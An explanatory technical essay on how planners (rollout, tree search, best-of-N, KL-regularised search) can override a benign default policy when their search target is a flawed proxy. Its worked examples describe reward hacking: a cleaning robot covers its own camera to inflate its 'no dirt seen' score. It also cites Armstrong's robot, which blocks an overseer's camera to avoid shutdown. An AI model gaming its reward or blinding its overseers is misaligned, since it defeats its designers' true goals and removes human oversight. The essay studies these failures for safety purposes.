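# When a planner's search target overrides a benign default policy

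## Planners, search targets and default policies

A planner is a procedure that predicts the results of candidate action sequences, scores them and acts on the best. Game programs and many robot controllers work this way. The agent often also has a default policy, a simpler way of acting that it would follow without search. The planner's score is its search target, which only approximates the true objective, what the designers want. The planner may override the default policy by choosing an action that the policy would rarely or never take. This can be the purpose of searching, as when a game program finds a better move than its first guess. But when the search target differs from the true objective, an override can also lead an agent that behaved acceptably into behaviour nobody wanted, and more search can make that more likely.

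### The robot and its camera

Suppose a robot cleans one patch of floor per step. While it cleans, its search target gives a reward of 1 per step for "no dirt seen", and the true objective also gives 1 per step. The robot can also cover its own camera, which takes 3 steps that earn no reward. After that, the target gives 2 per step whatever the robot does, perhaps because the code counts a blank image as two clean patches. The true objective gives 0 because the robot can no longer clean.

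The planner compares the two plans' predicted results over the next H steps, where H is its lookahead depth.

| Lookahead depth H | Cleaning scores H | Covering scores 2(H − 3) | The planner's choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | clean |
| 5 | 5 | 4 | clean |
| 6 | 6 | 6 | indifferent |
| 7 | 7 | 8 | cover the camera |
| 20 | 20 | 34 | cover the camera |

So the planner keeps cleaning at search depths up to 5 and covers the camera from depth 7. Cleaning first and covering later is no better, because each step of delay replaces a reward of 2 with a reward of 1. Over 20 steps, covering the camera raises the target's total from 20 to 34 and lowers the true return from 20 to 0. The target is equally wrong at every depth, but a depth-5 search is too shallow for covering the camera to score higher than cleaning.

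The size of the faulty reward matters too. If a blank picture gave a reward of 1 per step, covering would score H − 3 and lose at every depth, so capping the reward at 1 would fix this robot, but the fix does not generalise. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes an office robot that earns reward for not seeing any messes and closes its eyes, and points out that capping the reward would not stop it. The cap also fails for the camera robot if the target subtracts 0.1 for each step of scrubbing. Cleaning then scores 0.9H and the capped covering plan still scores H − 3, so the cap only moves the depth beyond which covering wins, to 30.

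An older, similar example shows how small the gain can be. In Stuart Armstrong's *a toy model of the control problem*, a robot is meant to push one block into a hole, and an overseer with a camera switches it off when a block appears there. *DQN agent in toy control problem*, a page on a version with a learning agent, dates Armstrong's write-up to September 2015. Each block in the hole earns the reward with probability 0.99, so six blocks raise the chance from 0.99 to 0.999999999999. If the robot's model of the world includes the camera and the overseer's reaction, its best plan is to push a block in front of the lens and then push several into the hole, even though this gains at most a hundredth of a reward. *MONA* (2025) uses a gridworld based on the same idea for training experiments.

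### What a planner is made of

The example is a small Markov decision process, the standard model of step-by-step decisions. Browne, Powley and colleagues (2012), in *A Survey of Monte Carlo Tree Search Methods*, list its four components: states, actions, a transition model and a reward function. A *state* is the situation at one moment, here the dirt on the floor, the robot's position and how much of the camera is covered. An *action* is what the robot does in one step. The transition model gives the probability of each next state after each action, and a planner works with an approximation of it, the *dynamics model*. *Reward* is the payment for one step. *Return* is the sum of the rewards, often with a discount factor γ below 1 that makes later rewards count for less:

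$$G = \sum_{t} \gamma^t r_t$$

The sums for the robot use γ = 1 and stop at step 20. A *policy* maps each state to an action, or to probabilities over actions. The value of a policy is its average return.

Bhardwaj, Choudhury and Boots (2020), in *Blending MPC & Value Function Approximation for Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, describe the loop that many robot controllers run, model-predictive control. From the current state the controller searches for the best plan over H steps, executes one action, and then searches again from wherever that action led. Written with rewards instead of costs, the score of a plan is

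$$\hat J = \sum_{i=0}^{H-1} \gamma^i\, \hat r(s_i, a_i) + \gamma^H\, \hat V(s_H)$$

where the hats mark approximations. The last term is the *leaf value*, an estimate of everything that follows the last step the planner simulates. The camera robot has a leaf value of zero, so anything beyond depth H counts for nothing.

A planner that replans at every step can finish covering the camera even at a depth where it would never start, which the table does not show. Suppose the robot has already done one of the three steps of covering by accident. Covering now needs only 2 more unpaid steps, so at depth 5 it scores 2 × (5 − 2) = 6 against 5 for cleaning, and the planner finishes the job. At depth 6 the two options tie at first, but a planner that breaks ties with a fair coin will probably start covering within a few steps. It tosses again at every step while it is still cleaning, and once it has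 taken one step of covering, it continues because the next comparison is 8 for covering against 6 for cleaning. The chance that it is still cleaning after five steps is 1 in 32.

### Default policies, and what makes one benign

The cleaning robot's default policy might be a hand-written routine that drives to the nearest dirty patch and scrubs it. In recent work it is more often a policy trained to imitate demonstrations. Bakshi and Bose (2026), in *Goodhart in the Planner*, give a clear example with simulated robots. They clone a policy from recorded behaviour and let a planner draw 256 plans, called *proposals*, of 20 steps each around what the cloned policy would do. The search target is a reward model they trained on preference labels, which record which of two stretches of behaviour a labeller judged better. The true objective is the simulator's own reward, which they sum only for evaluation.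 Other papers call the default policy the base, reference, prior or anchor policy.

A default policy is *benign* if its behaviour is acceptable by the true objective in the situations where it normally runs. A benign policy may still give some probability to a bad action, and it may be dangerous in other situations. Amodei and colleagues note, for example, that cleaning strategies learned in an office might be dangerous on a factory floor. A benign policy also need not perform well. A slow, clumsy cleaner that breaks nothing is benign, but search could still improve it a great deal.

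"Default policy" means something else in the literature on Monte Carlo tree search, a family of planners that became famous through the game of Go. The program grows a tree of possible moves and plays each promising line out to the end of the game to see who wins. Browne and colleagues call the policy that chooses moves in these simulated games the default policy, and in the simplest case it chooses uniformly at random. *Learning to Play* (2026) also distinguishes several policies inside the algorithm and lists "default policy" as a name for the one used in playouts. This policy is used to estimate how good a position is and never acts in the world, so it is closer to a leaf value than to anything the agent would do on its own.

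The target in the camera example looks fine as long as the default policy controls the robot. During the cleaning routine, "no dirt seen" and a clean floor go together, so a designer who checked the target against the robot's ordinary behaviour would find perfect agreement. Goodhart's law is that such agreement tends to break once someone optimises the measure. LessWrong's *Goodhart's Law* illustrates this with the Soviet story of a factory that was graded on the number of shoes it made and turned to making many tiny ones. It also points to Scott Garrabrant's division of such failures into four kinds. In Amodei and colleagues' version, the office robot's cleaning success is normally proportional to the bleach it uses, so a designer rewards it for using bleach, and it pours bleach down the drain. In both cases the correlation held for ordinary behaviour, but a planner searches beyond ordinary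 behaviour for something that scores higher.

### Best-of-N and KL divergence

The simplest planner is *best-of-N*, which draws N candidates from the default policy, scores each one and keeps the highest-scoring one. It needs no search tree, and for single answers it needs no dynamics model. It can still change behaviour a great deal. If the default policy produces a particular odd answer in 1% of draws, and the target scores that answer above all others, best-of-100 returns it 63% of the time.

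*KL divergence* puts a number on how far such a choice has moved from the default policy. For a new distribution p and a reference q it is

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_x p(x)\,\ln\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$$

in nats, or in bits with a base-2 logarithm. It is zero when the two distributions agree and infinite when p gives weight to something q never does. Putting all the weight on one of 256 equally weighted proposals costs ln 256, about 5.5 nats or exactly 8 bits. The number measures distance only. A planner that finds a brilliant move and a planner that covers a camera can be equally far from where they started.

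The planner in Bakshi and Bose combines the two ideas. It weights each proposal in proportion to exp(Ĵ/λ), where Ĵ is the proposal's score and λ is the *temperature*, then executes the first action of the weighted average and replans. These weights maximise the average score minus λ times the KL divergence from equal weights. At a very high temperature, every proposal counts about the same, so there is in effect no search. As the temperature falls to zero, the planner becomes best-of-N over whole plans. Temperature, the number of proposals and lookahead depth together set the *search strength*, which is how strongly the planner selects for the target.

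### Three errors that can mislead a planner

A plan's score depends on estimates of the reward, the predicted states and the leaf value, and each can be wrong separately. The camera robot has a wrong reward. Suppose the robot instead has a correct target, 1 for each patch it really cleans, but a wrong dynamics model. The model predicts that after 3 steps spent fitting a wider brush, the robot will clean two patches per step, but the brush actually jams permanently. The predicted scores are again H for cleaning and 2(H − 3) for fitting the brush first, the planner again departs from cleaning at depth 7, and the true return is again 0. A wrong leaf value can cause the same failure even with a correct reward and a correct model, if it rates the state "brush fitted" highly enough to outweigh the three patches left uncleaned during the fitting.

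All three produce an override, but only the camera robot has a wrong goal. Amodei and colleagues make a similar distinction: a wrong objective leads to harm even with perfect learning and unlimited data, whereas a system with the right objective and bad beliefs would behave correctly if its beliefs were correct. The two faults therefore need different repairs. More data about brushes fixes the second robot, but more data about cameras makes the camera robot's plan more reliable. Armstrong's robot similarly needs an accurate model of its overseer before it can block the lens.

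*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives matching definitions for the first two errors. Two reward functions are *hackable* if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. This definition comes from *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022), which gives the example of a cleaning robot whose proxy reward is 1 for cleaning the attic and 0 for cleaning the bedroom and kitchen together, while the true rewards are 1 and 2. In the camera example, the true objective ranks cleaning above covering, 20 to 0, and the target ranks covering above cleaning, 34 to 20. Two dynamics models are *exploitable* if, with the reward held fixed, they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. Both definitions require only that such a pair exists. A given planner may not reach it, and the depth-5 robot does not.

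The same paper proves that every case of model exploitation has a counterpart in reward hacking, in which the dynamics are correct but an altered reward reverses the ranking of the same two policies. This suggests it may be hard to tell from a bad choice alone which error caused it. Not every case of reward hacking has a counterpart in model exploitation, however. If neither the reward nor the policies depend on the state, no error in the dynamics model can change any ranking, though a wrong reward still can. For nearly any finite list of policies, a designer can also find a reward that differs from the true one but never reverses the true ranking. The paper gives a counterexample to the corresponding guarantee for dynamics models.

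Lookahead depth affects the errors differently. Bhardwaj and colleagues show that the damage from a wrong dynamics model can grow with depth, since each predicted step starts from the last one's mistake. Their example is a robot that pushes objects around with a model in which nothing rolls or slides away; it keeps over-correcting and finally drives the object off the table. Leaf-value errors shrink with depth. *TD-M(PC)$^2$* (2025) restates a bound on how much return an H-step planner can lose. It has one term for the dynamics model, one for failing to find the best plan, and one for a leaf-value error of at most ξ, which comes to

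$$\frac{2\gamma^H}{1-\gamma^H}\,\xi$$

With γ = 0.95, this is 38ξ for a one-step search and about 1.1ξ at depth 20, which is a good reason to search deeper, provided the reward is correct.

The bound in that paper takes the reward as given. The theorem in Bhardwaj and colleagues allows for an error of at most α in the per-step cost in every state, but it is of little use against a flaw like the camera. There the target assigns 2 where the true reward is 0, so α is at least 2. At γ = 0.95, the cost term alone then allows a loss of 80, although the robot's maximum possible return is only 20. Guarantees of this kind suit small errors spread over the whole problem better than a single large error in the target.

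In practice, an error in the model can also cause an error in the goal. Klassen, McIlraith and Muise (2022), in *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models*, observe that people used to build a planning model and its goal together by hand, so the goal covered whatever the model could change. When the model is learned from data, the person who writes the goal may not know everything it contains. Someone asked to write a goal that moves a robot across a room may never think of the vase in its path. In one of the cases they list, the learned model wrongly shows a side effect as impossible, so the designer, relying on the model, leaves that side effect out of the goal. Correcting the model afterwards does not add the side effect to the goal.

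## How lookahead departs from the default policy

The shortest lookahead is a single step. The planner simulates each action it could take now, with the default policy making every later decision. It adds up the target's rewards in each simulation, takes the action with the highest total, and repeats the comparison at the next state. Control theorists call this *rollout*. Each comparison changes only one decision, so rollout is about the smallest change that turns a default policy into a planner.

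### Rollout and its guarantee

Tesauro and Galperin (2025), in *On-line Policy Improvement using Monte-Carlo Search*, report backgammon experiments from the 1990s. The dice make one simulated game weak evidence about a move, and the roughly 20 legal moves often differ by only about a hundredth of a point. Their program therefore used a method called rollout, which played out the promising candidates thousands of times with the default policy moving for both sides. A simple neural network that lost 0.52 points per game to the much stronger program TD-Gammon lost only about 0.01 when rollout chose its moves. On about 800 test positions, rollout cut the average loss per move by a factor of 2.5 for a default policy that moved at random and by a factor of 3 to 4 for the simple networks. A shortened rollout cut TD-Gammon's loss by a factor of 6.6, but Tesauro and Galperin advise some suspicion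 of that figure because TD-Gammon also produced the data that graded the moves.

The size of the gains from rollout surprised researchers. *Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (2024) attributes such gains to rollout being equivalent to a step of Newton's method, a fast way of solving equations. In backgammon the search target, points won, was also the true objective, so a better score meant better play.

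Theory guarantees the direction of the change but not its size. *Multiagent Rollout Algorithms and Reinforcement Learning* (2019) states the result for general control problems: from every state, the rollout policy does at least as well as the default policy. Li and Bertsekas (2024), in *Most Likely Sequence Generation for n-Grams, Transformers, HMMs, and Markov Chains*, give a short proof that works backward from the end. Write $V^{\mu}_k(s)$ for the target score that the default policy μ collects from state s with k steps left, and $V^{\text{roll}}_k(s)$ for what rollout collects. With no steps left both are zero. Suppose rollout is at least as good with k − 1 steps left. If its choice ã leads to state s̃, and the default action μ(s) would have led to s′, then

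$$V^{\text{roll}}_k(s) = \hat r(s,\tilde a) + V^{\text{roll}}_{k-1}(\tilde s) \;\ge\; \hat r(s,\tilde a) + V^{\mu}_{k-1}(\tilde s) \;\ge\; \hat r(s,\mu(s)) + V^{\mu}_{k-1}(s') = V^{\mu}_k(s)$$

The first inequality is the assumption about k − 1 steps. The second holds because rollout picked ã, the action with the highest total, from candidates that included the default action. The same argument works with chance events if averages replace the single next states.

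Every quantity in that chain is a sum of target rewards $\hat r$, so the guarantee is only that rollout never does worse as measured by the target. For the guarantee to hold for the true objective, the target would have to score both the old plan and the new one correctly, and the camera robot's target does not.

The proof also requires exact evaluation. *Nonmyopic Global Optimisation via Approximate Dynamic Programming* (2024) states that rollout keeps its guarantee only with perfect knowledge of the dynamics. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) specifies that the leaf value must be the value of an actual policy; one-step lookahead from an arbitrary estimate has no such guarantee. In *Towards Optimal Policy Improvement*, Oren, Vadocz and colleagues (2026) formally separate *greedification* from policy improvement. A greedification step raises the average score under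 the planner's estimates, even if they are wrong. It is guaranteed to produce a better policy only if those estimates equal the default policy's real returns.

The robot with the jamming brush does not meet this condition, but the camera robot can meet it completely, in which case the theorem correctly implies a higher target score.

### A short search is not necessarily short-sighted

With a leaf value of zero, the camera robot began covering the camera only at search depth 7. Now suppose 20 steps remain and, as in rollout, the leaf value is the target score that the default policy would collect after the search ends.

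At depth 1, the robot compares cleaning throughout, worth 20, with covering the camera for one step and then cleaning, worth 19, so it cleans. At depth 2, any plan that starts covering the camera is still worth at most 19, because the default policy would leave the covering unfinished and return to cleaning. At depth 3, the search can finish covering the camera. Those three steps score nothing, but each of the remaining 17 steps then scores 2 under the search target, even though the default policy keeps cleaning. Covering the camera is therefore worth 34, compared with 20 for cleaning, so the robot covers it.

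All 34 points come from the leaf value. The search only had to be long enough to contain the three unusual steps. So a cap on lookahead depth may protect less than it seems to, because a good leaf value accounts for the target's long-run consequences even when the search is short. The guarantee also holds for rollout with several steps of lookahead, since Li and Bertsekas note that the same induction works there. The target's total rises as guaranteed, but the true return still falls to zero.

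Oren and colleagues consider a planner that chooses freely inside some set of states and values every exit from the set at the default policy's value. They prove that its best plan scores at least as high as changing a single action and then returning to the default policy. In the camera example, the best plan scores 34 and the single change scores 20.

The same pattern can be useful. In one of Li and Bertsekas's examples, the search target is the probability of a whole sequence, and the default policy always takes the most likely next state. From state 1, the chain stays there with probability p or moves to state 2 with probability 1 − p. From state 2, it returns to state 1 with probability p or moves to state 3, which it never leaves. If p is 0.6, the default policy never leaves state 1, and its 20-step sequence has probability 0.6²⁰, or about 0.00004. One-step rollout also stays in state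 1, because the default policy would return there from state 2. Rollout with two-step lookahead finds the route to state 3, which has probability 0.4², or 0.16.

In experiments on 50 randomly generated chains, rollout with one to five steps of lookahead recovered roughly 60% to 90% of the gap between the default policy's sequence and the best possible one. Deeper lookahead usually improved the sequences, but in a few cases three steps did worse than one or two.

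When simulating to the end would take too much computation, programs use a learned leaf value instead. Tesauro and Galperin cut their TD-Gammon rollouts off after 7 steps and used the network to estimate the rest. AlphaZero learned Go and chess by playing against itself. Its network's value output predicts the result of the game under the program's current policy, as *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* (2023) describes. Such estimates can make shallow search very effective. In *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) studied MuZero, a relative of AlphaZero that learns its own model, on eight tasks. Two-step search during training was enough to produce surprisingly strong policies, even in Go on a small board.

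A learned leaf value would be less reliable for the camera robot. A default policy that almost never covers the camera provides almost no examples of what happens afterward, so the network has to extrapolate. Its estimates could cause a short search to miss the flawed reward or overestimate it.

### Tree search with a policy prior

Rollout can also miss a good plan because it assumes that the default policy takes over after the search. Frankston and Howard (2026), in *Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies*, give a small game in which going left ends at once with 1 point, and going right leads to a second choice between −3 and 2. If the default policy picks at random, rollout values going right at −0.5 and goes left. A tree search improves the second choice as well as the first. With 1,003 simulations, their variant values going right at about 1.98 and does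 so with probability 0.984.

*Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization* (Grill et al., 2020) describes how AlphaZero builds its tree. Each simulation starts at the current state and follows the actions with the highest selection score until it reaches the edge of the tree (*selection*). It adds one new state there (*expansion*) and estimates that state's value, either with the value network or by playing on at random (*evaluation*). It then uses the result to update the value estimate and visit count of each action along the path (*backup*). After the last simulation, AlphaZero acts according to how often it visited each action at the root.

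The selection score is the PUCT formula:

$$Q(s,a) + c\,\pi_0(a|s)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b n(s,b)}}{1+n(s,a)}$$

Q(s,a) is the current estimate of the action's value, n(s,a) the number of visits so far, and c a constant. The *prior* π₀ is the probability that the policy network assigns to the action before any search, so it serves as the default policy. The second term is a bonus that is large for actions the prior favours and shrinks as the search visits them.

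A small prior mainly delays the search's first try of an action. In a simplified camera robot example, "clean" and "cover" are single moves at the root, with priors 0.999 and 0.001. Their scores are divided by 34, which makes cleaning worth 0.59 and covering 1, and c is set to 1. In Grill and colleagues' version, an untried action starts at the lowest value in the tree, here cleaning's 0.59, so only the bonus separates the two moves and the first 999 simulations go to cleaning. The 1,000th tries covering and returns a value of 1. Cleaning's bonus is then too small to make up the difference, and every simulation goes to covering until about the 170,000th. At 999 simulations there is no sign of an override, but covering has half the visits at 2,000 and nine-tenths at 10,000.

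How soon the search tries covering depends heavily on the starting value of untried actions. Frankston and Howard's pseudocode sets this value to zero, so the search would not try covering until about 350,000 simulations. A designer who tested the robot with fewer simulations would see only cleaning.

Tree search also has a weaker guarantee than exact rollout. *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* notes that tree search improves the policy only if its value estimates are accurate enough. *Evaluating Game Difficulty in Tetris Block Puzzle* (2026) reports that AlphaZero's search does not guarantee improvement when the number of simulations is small, a problem that a later version, Gumbel AlphaZero, addresses. Even in Gumbel AlphaZero, "improvement" means a better score on the search target.

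### The penalty for leaving the prior

AlphaZero's designers wrote the PUCT formula by hand, as a rule for dividing up simulations. Grill and colleagues showed that the resulting visit frequencies approximately solve an optimisation problem. With N simulations and |A| actions, they track the policy

$$\bar\pi = \arg\max_{\pi}\Big[\sum_a \pi(a)\,Q(a) - \lambda_N\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi)\Big], \qquad \lambda_N = c\,\frac{\sqrt N}{|A|+N}$$

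The search maximises expected value minus a penalty for moving away from the prior. For a large number of simulations N, the penalty's weight λ_N is close to c/√N, so a hundred times as many simulations cut it to about a tenth. A larger simulation budget therefore strengthens the search even if the constant c stays the same.

Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021) use the result in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* to keep search close to human play in chess, Go and Diplomacy, but they print a plus sign before the KL term, which would reward the search for leaving the prior. Their explanation that the search is pulled toward the prior fits only a minus sign, which Grill and colleagues and Frankston and Howard both use.

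Frankston and Howard also give a short derivation that confirms it. Differentiate the objective with respect to the probability of action a:

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial \pi(a)}\Big[\sum_b \pi(b)Q(b) - \lambda_N \mathrm{KL}(\pi_0\|\pi)\Big] = Q(a) + \lambda_N\frac{\pi_0(a)}{\pi(a)}$$

Now put in the visit share n(a)/N for π(a) and c/√N for λ_N. The result is the PUCT score, apart from the 1 in its denominator. Each simulation therefore goes to the action whose larger share would raise the objective fastest. At the optimum all the scores are equal, which gives

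$$\bar\pi(a) = \frac{\lambda_N\,\pi_0(a)}{u - Q(a)}$$

where u is the common score, set so that the probabilities add up to 1.

This solution is computed directly from the current values Q, while the visit counts adjust to those values only over further simulations. In the example above, the exact solution's probability of covering would jump to about 92% as soon as the 1,000th simulation returned its result, when covering has been visited only once. Grill and colleagues propose acting, searching and training with the exact solution. In the video game Ms. Pacman, their version did much better than MuZero with 5 simulations per move and slightly better with 50. Because it makes better use of each simulation, it would probably override the default policy sooner if the target were faulty.

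The direction of the KL term matters as well. Many other methods use KL(π‖π₀), with the two policies the other way round, and the solution is then a softmax:

$$\pi(a) \propto \pi_0(a)\,\exp\big(Q(a)/\lambda\big)$$

Here λ acts as a temperature. Suppose the camera robot chooses between its two plans by this rule, with a prior of 0.001 on covering and 0.999 on cleaning, a temperature of 1 and, as in the original table, a leaf value of zero. The odds of covering are then

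$$\frac{0.001}{0.999}\,e^{\,2(H-3)-H} = \frac{e^{\,H-6}}{999}$$

The next table compares this with the AlphaZero form at a fixed weight of 1.

| Lookahead depth H | Covering's lead in score | Probability of covering, softmax | Probability of covering, AlphaZero form |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7 | 1 | 0.003 | 0.03 |
| 8 | 2 | 0.007 | 0.50 |
| 12 | 6 | 0.29 | 0.83 |
| 13 | 7 | 0.52 | 0.86 |
| 20 | 14 | 0.999 | 0.93 |

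Under the softmax, covering becomes the more likely plan when its lead, H − 6, exceeds the prior's penalty, λ ln 999, which is 6.9 at temperature 1. Each extra step of lookahead adds 1 to the lead but doesn't change the penalty. Reducing the prior from one in a thousand to one in a million would only move the crossover from depth 13 to depth 20. Doubling the temperature would have about the same effect.

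The AlphaZero form shifts away from the default plan of cleaning earlier than the softmax does, but it always gives cleaning some probability. When the lead is large, cleaning's share is about λ divided by the lead. At depth 20 this is still 7%, compared with less than 0.1% under the softmax. Frankston and Howard describe the same behaviour in a game with two slot machines, where the share of simulations that try the worse machine falls only as 1/√N.

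The penalty stays fixed because covering the camera takes only a few unusual actions, after which the robot earns reward at every step whatever it does. If the robot instead had to keep holding a cloth over the lens, and the default policy would do that with probability 0.01 at each step, every extra step would add 4.6 to the penalty and only 1 to the lead. At temperature 1, deeper search would then never make the plan attractive. A prior therefore protects much better against a flaw that takes sustained unusual behaviour to exploit than against one that a few unusual actions can trigger permanently.

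AlphaZero-style programs also rescale their values so that the lowest in the tree becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. Covering's lead then cannot exceed 1, however deep the search goes. Rescaling removes much of the effect of depth shown in the table, but the weight λ_N still shrinks with more simulations, which reduces the prior's influence.

### How depth multiplies selection

A six-step lookahead with ten options at each step has 10⁶ possible plans. Tesauro and Galperin point out that the computation needed to search every branch grows exponentially with depth, while the computation needed for rollouts grows only linearly. This is one reason planners sample plans instead of listing them all.

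Best-of-N over whole plans shows how much selection this allows. Rank the default policy's plans by target score and let v be a plan's position, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. A single draw is equally likely to land anywhere. The best of N draws lands at v with density $N v^{N-1}$, and its KL divergence from a single draw is

$$\int_0^1 N v^{N-1}\,\ln\!\big(N v^{N-1}\big)\,dv = \ln N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

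This is about one nat less than ln N, the divergence from picking one plan from a fixed list of N equally likely plans, because the winning plan still varies between batches of draws. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) shows that the formula is an upper bound in general. The true divergence is smaller when several draws can produce the same plan.

For a million plans, the bound is 13.8 − 1, or 12.8 nats. A planner that drew ten actions at each of six steps and kept the best one each time would make 60 draws instead of a million. It would move at most ln 10 − 0.9, or 1.4 nats, from the default policy per step, and at most 8.4 nats in total.

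The distance in nats does not reflect whether a method compares single actions or whole plans. Suppose the default policy takes a stray covering step once in a hundred steps. Over 20 steps it would complete the covering only about one time in a thousand, so it is close to benign. A planner that picks the best of ten actions at each step will have a covering step among its candidates about 10% of the time. If it scores each action by one-step rollout, it never starts the covering, because the first covering step scores 19, against 20 for cleaning. Whole-plan search scores the three covering steps together. Only about one six-step plan in 51,000 completes the covering, but a million draws will almost certainly include several. With the default policy's leaf value and 20 steps left, each plan that completes the covering scores between 31 and 34, against 20 for a plan that only cleans.

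## When searching harder for a wrong target does harm

Searching harder for a wrong target often raises the true return at first and then lowers it. The decline begins when, among the plans the planner already favours, those with higher target scores no longer tend to have higher true returns. Bakshi and Bose state this as an exact condition.

### The correlation condition

Let q be the default policy's distribution over plans, Ĵ a plan's target score and J its true return. The planner picks a plan with probability proportional to $q\,e^{\eta\hat J}$, where η = 1/λ, so η grows as the temperature λ falls. Write $\mathbb{E}_\eta$ for an average under these weights. Then

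$$\mathbb{E}_\eta[J]=\frac{\mathbb{E}_q[J e^{\eta\hat J}]}{\mathbb{E}_q[e^{\eta\hat J}]}$$

$$\frac{d}{d\eta}\,\mathbb{E}_\eta[J]=\frac{\mathbb{E}_q[J\hat J e^{\eta\hat J}]}{\mathbb{E}_q[e^{\eta\hat J}]}-\frac{\mathbb{E}_q[J e^{\eta\hat J}]}{\mathbb{E}_q[e^{\eta\hat J}]}\cdot\frac{\mathbb{E}_q[\hat J e^{\eta\hat J}]}{\mathbb{E}_q[e^{\eta\hat J}]}$$

$$\phantom{\frac{d}{d\eta}\,\mathbb{E}_\eta[J]}=\mathbb{E}_\eta[J\hat J]-\mathbb{E}_\eta[J]\,\mathbb{E}_\eta[\hat J]=\mathrm{Cov}_\eta(J,\hat J)$$

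Lowering the temperature therefore raises the expected true return if and only if true and target returns are positively correlated under the planner's current weights. If the target is the true objective, their covariance is a variance, which can't be negative, so the expected return never falls. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, proves a stronger result for language-model training that reweights outputs by the same exponential. When the reward measures true quality, the chance that an output clears any given quality bar never falls.

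Suppose the camera robot has a wrong search target, and its default policy cleans at half speed with probability 0.5, cleans properly with probability 0.499, and covers the camera with probability 0.001. The true and target returns are both 10 for cleaning at half speed and both 20 for cleaning properly, but covering the camera has a target return of 34 and a true return of 0.

| Temperature λ | Probability of covering | Average target score | Average true return |
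| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| no search | 0.1% | 15.0 | 15.0 |
| 10 | 0.6% | 17.4 | 17.2 |
| 5 | 2.8% | 19.2 | 18.3 |
| 4 | 5.8% | 20.1 | 18.1 |
| 2 | 69% | 29.6 | 6.3 |
| 1 | 99.96% | 34.0 | 0.01 |

The correlation between the two returns is 0.98 over the default policy's own plans. It falls to zero under the planner's weights at a temperature of about 4.7 and is negative beyond that.

The condition applies to a single plan drawn from the weights. The planner that Bakshi and Bose study averages its plans and keeps replanning, so its total return also depends on how much noisy proposals reduce it and on what happens beyond the lookahead.

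They also ask what a designer can guarantee without knowing J, if the designer knows only that the target's error has a standard deviation of at most σ across the proposals. If σ is at least as large as the standard deviation of the target scores, no choice of weights guarantees a gain. In the camera example, the standard deviation is about 1.1 for the error and 5.0 for the target scores, so a designer could guarantee some gain from gentle search. The table is consistent with this, but the guarantee does not extend to temperature 2.

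### Four kinds of Goodhart failure

David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant sort the ways in which a measure and a goal come apart into four kinds.

In a *regressional* failure, the score is the true value plus noise, so the top-scoring plan ranks first partly by luck. A robot that chooses cleaning routes using noisy dirt estimates gets a cleaner floor than average, but not as clean as it predicted. In an *extremal* failure, the relation between score and true value holds over the ordinary range but not outside it. A reward model trained on slow arm movements may rate faster ones higher, and the planner then swings the arm at a speed no labeller saw.

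The camera robot's failure is *causal*. A clean floor produces a clean picture, but changing the picture doesn't clean the floor. An *adversarial* failure requires a second agent with its own aims. If a purchasing planner always picks the supplier with the best reviews, suppliers have a reason to buy reviews.

The *optimizer's curse* is a well-known special case of regressional failure. Even if every estimate is unbiased, the estimate of the chosen option is too high on average. Take 256 plans of equal true value and give each score independent normal noise with standard deviation 1. The best score will be about 2.8 above the truth, and the planner gains nothing by choosing that plan. If the true values vary with the same spread as the noise, the best score will be about 4.0 above the mean, but that plan's true value will be only about 2.0 above it. In both cases the chosen plan is worth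 less than its score, but the planner does no worse than the default policy.

The optimizer's curse does damage when bad plans have noisier scores than good ones. Suppose a planner knows that 128 familiar plans are each worth exactly 1. Another 128 untested plans are each worth 0, and their scores are unbiased but have noise with standard deviation 1. At least one untested plan is practically certain to score above 1, so the planner will almost always pick an untested plan and earn 0. Picking at random from all 256 plans would earn 0.5 on average.

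Bakshi and Bose suggest a way to tell two of these failures apart in a running robot when the true return falls. If the target's score for the robot's actual behavior rises, they interpret the failure as extremal. If that score also falls, they interpret it as the optimizer's curse, where plans looked good when chosen but did not hold up after replanning. They present this as an interpretation and do not claim to have proven the mechanism.

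### Leaving something out of the target

Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell's *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020) examines a common mistake in setting a target: leaving something out. In its model, the world has several features and people want more of each, but resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one feature means less of another. The target includes only some of these features. Under these assumptions, an optimiser eventually pushes the omitted features down to their minimum. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues note in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) that the result can in some cases be arbitrarily bad.

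For example, suppose a robot can spend up to 10 units of effort on cleaning, c, and on care around the furniture, v. The true objective is c + 3v, but the planner's target is c. The default policy spends 3 units on each and leaves 4 idle, for a true score of 12. A planner that searches a little puts the idle effort into cleaning, which raises the true score to 7 + 9 = 16. With more search, it also moves effort from care to cleaning and ends at c = 10, v = 0, with a true score of 10, which is below the default policy's. If the true objective contained the logarithm of v, the true score would fall without limit as v approached 0.

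This result depends mainly on the resource assumption. If the planner could find a cleaning method that was also gentler on the furniture, optimising c would not have to reduce care. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that people do better if they can keep updating the target during optimisation.

### The geometry of a wrong reward

The effort example has the same shape as a general explanation that Karwowski and colleagues give for Markov decision processes. They describe a policy π by how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps discounted:

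$$d^\pi(s,a)=\sum_{t}\gamma^t\,P(s_t=s,\,a_t=a)$$

The expected return is then a weighted sum, $J(\pi)=\sum_{s,a} d^\pi(s,a)\,R(s,a)$, so each reward function is a direction in the space of these frequencies. The frequencies that policies can achieve form a convex region with flat sides, and maximising a reward means going as far as possible in its direction within that region.

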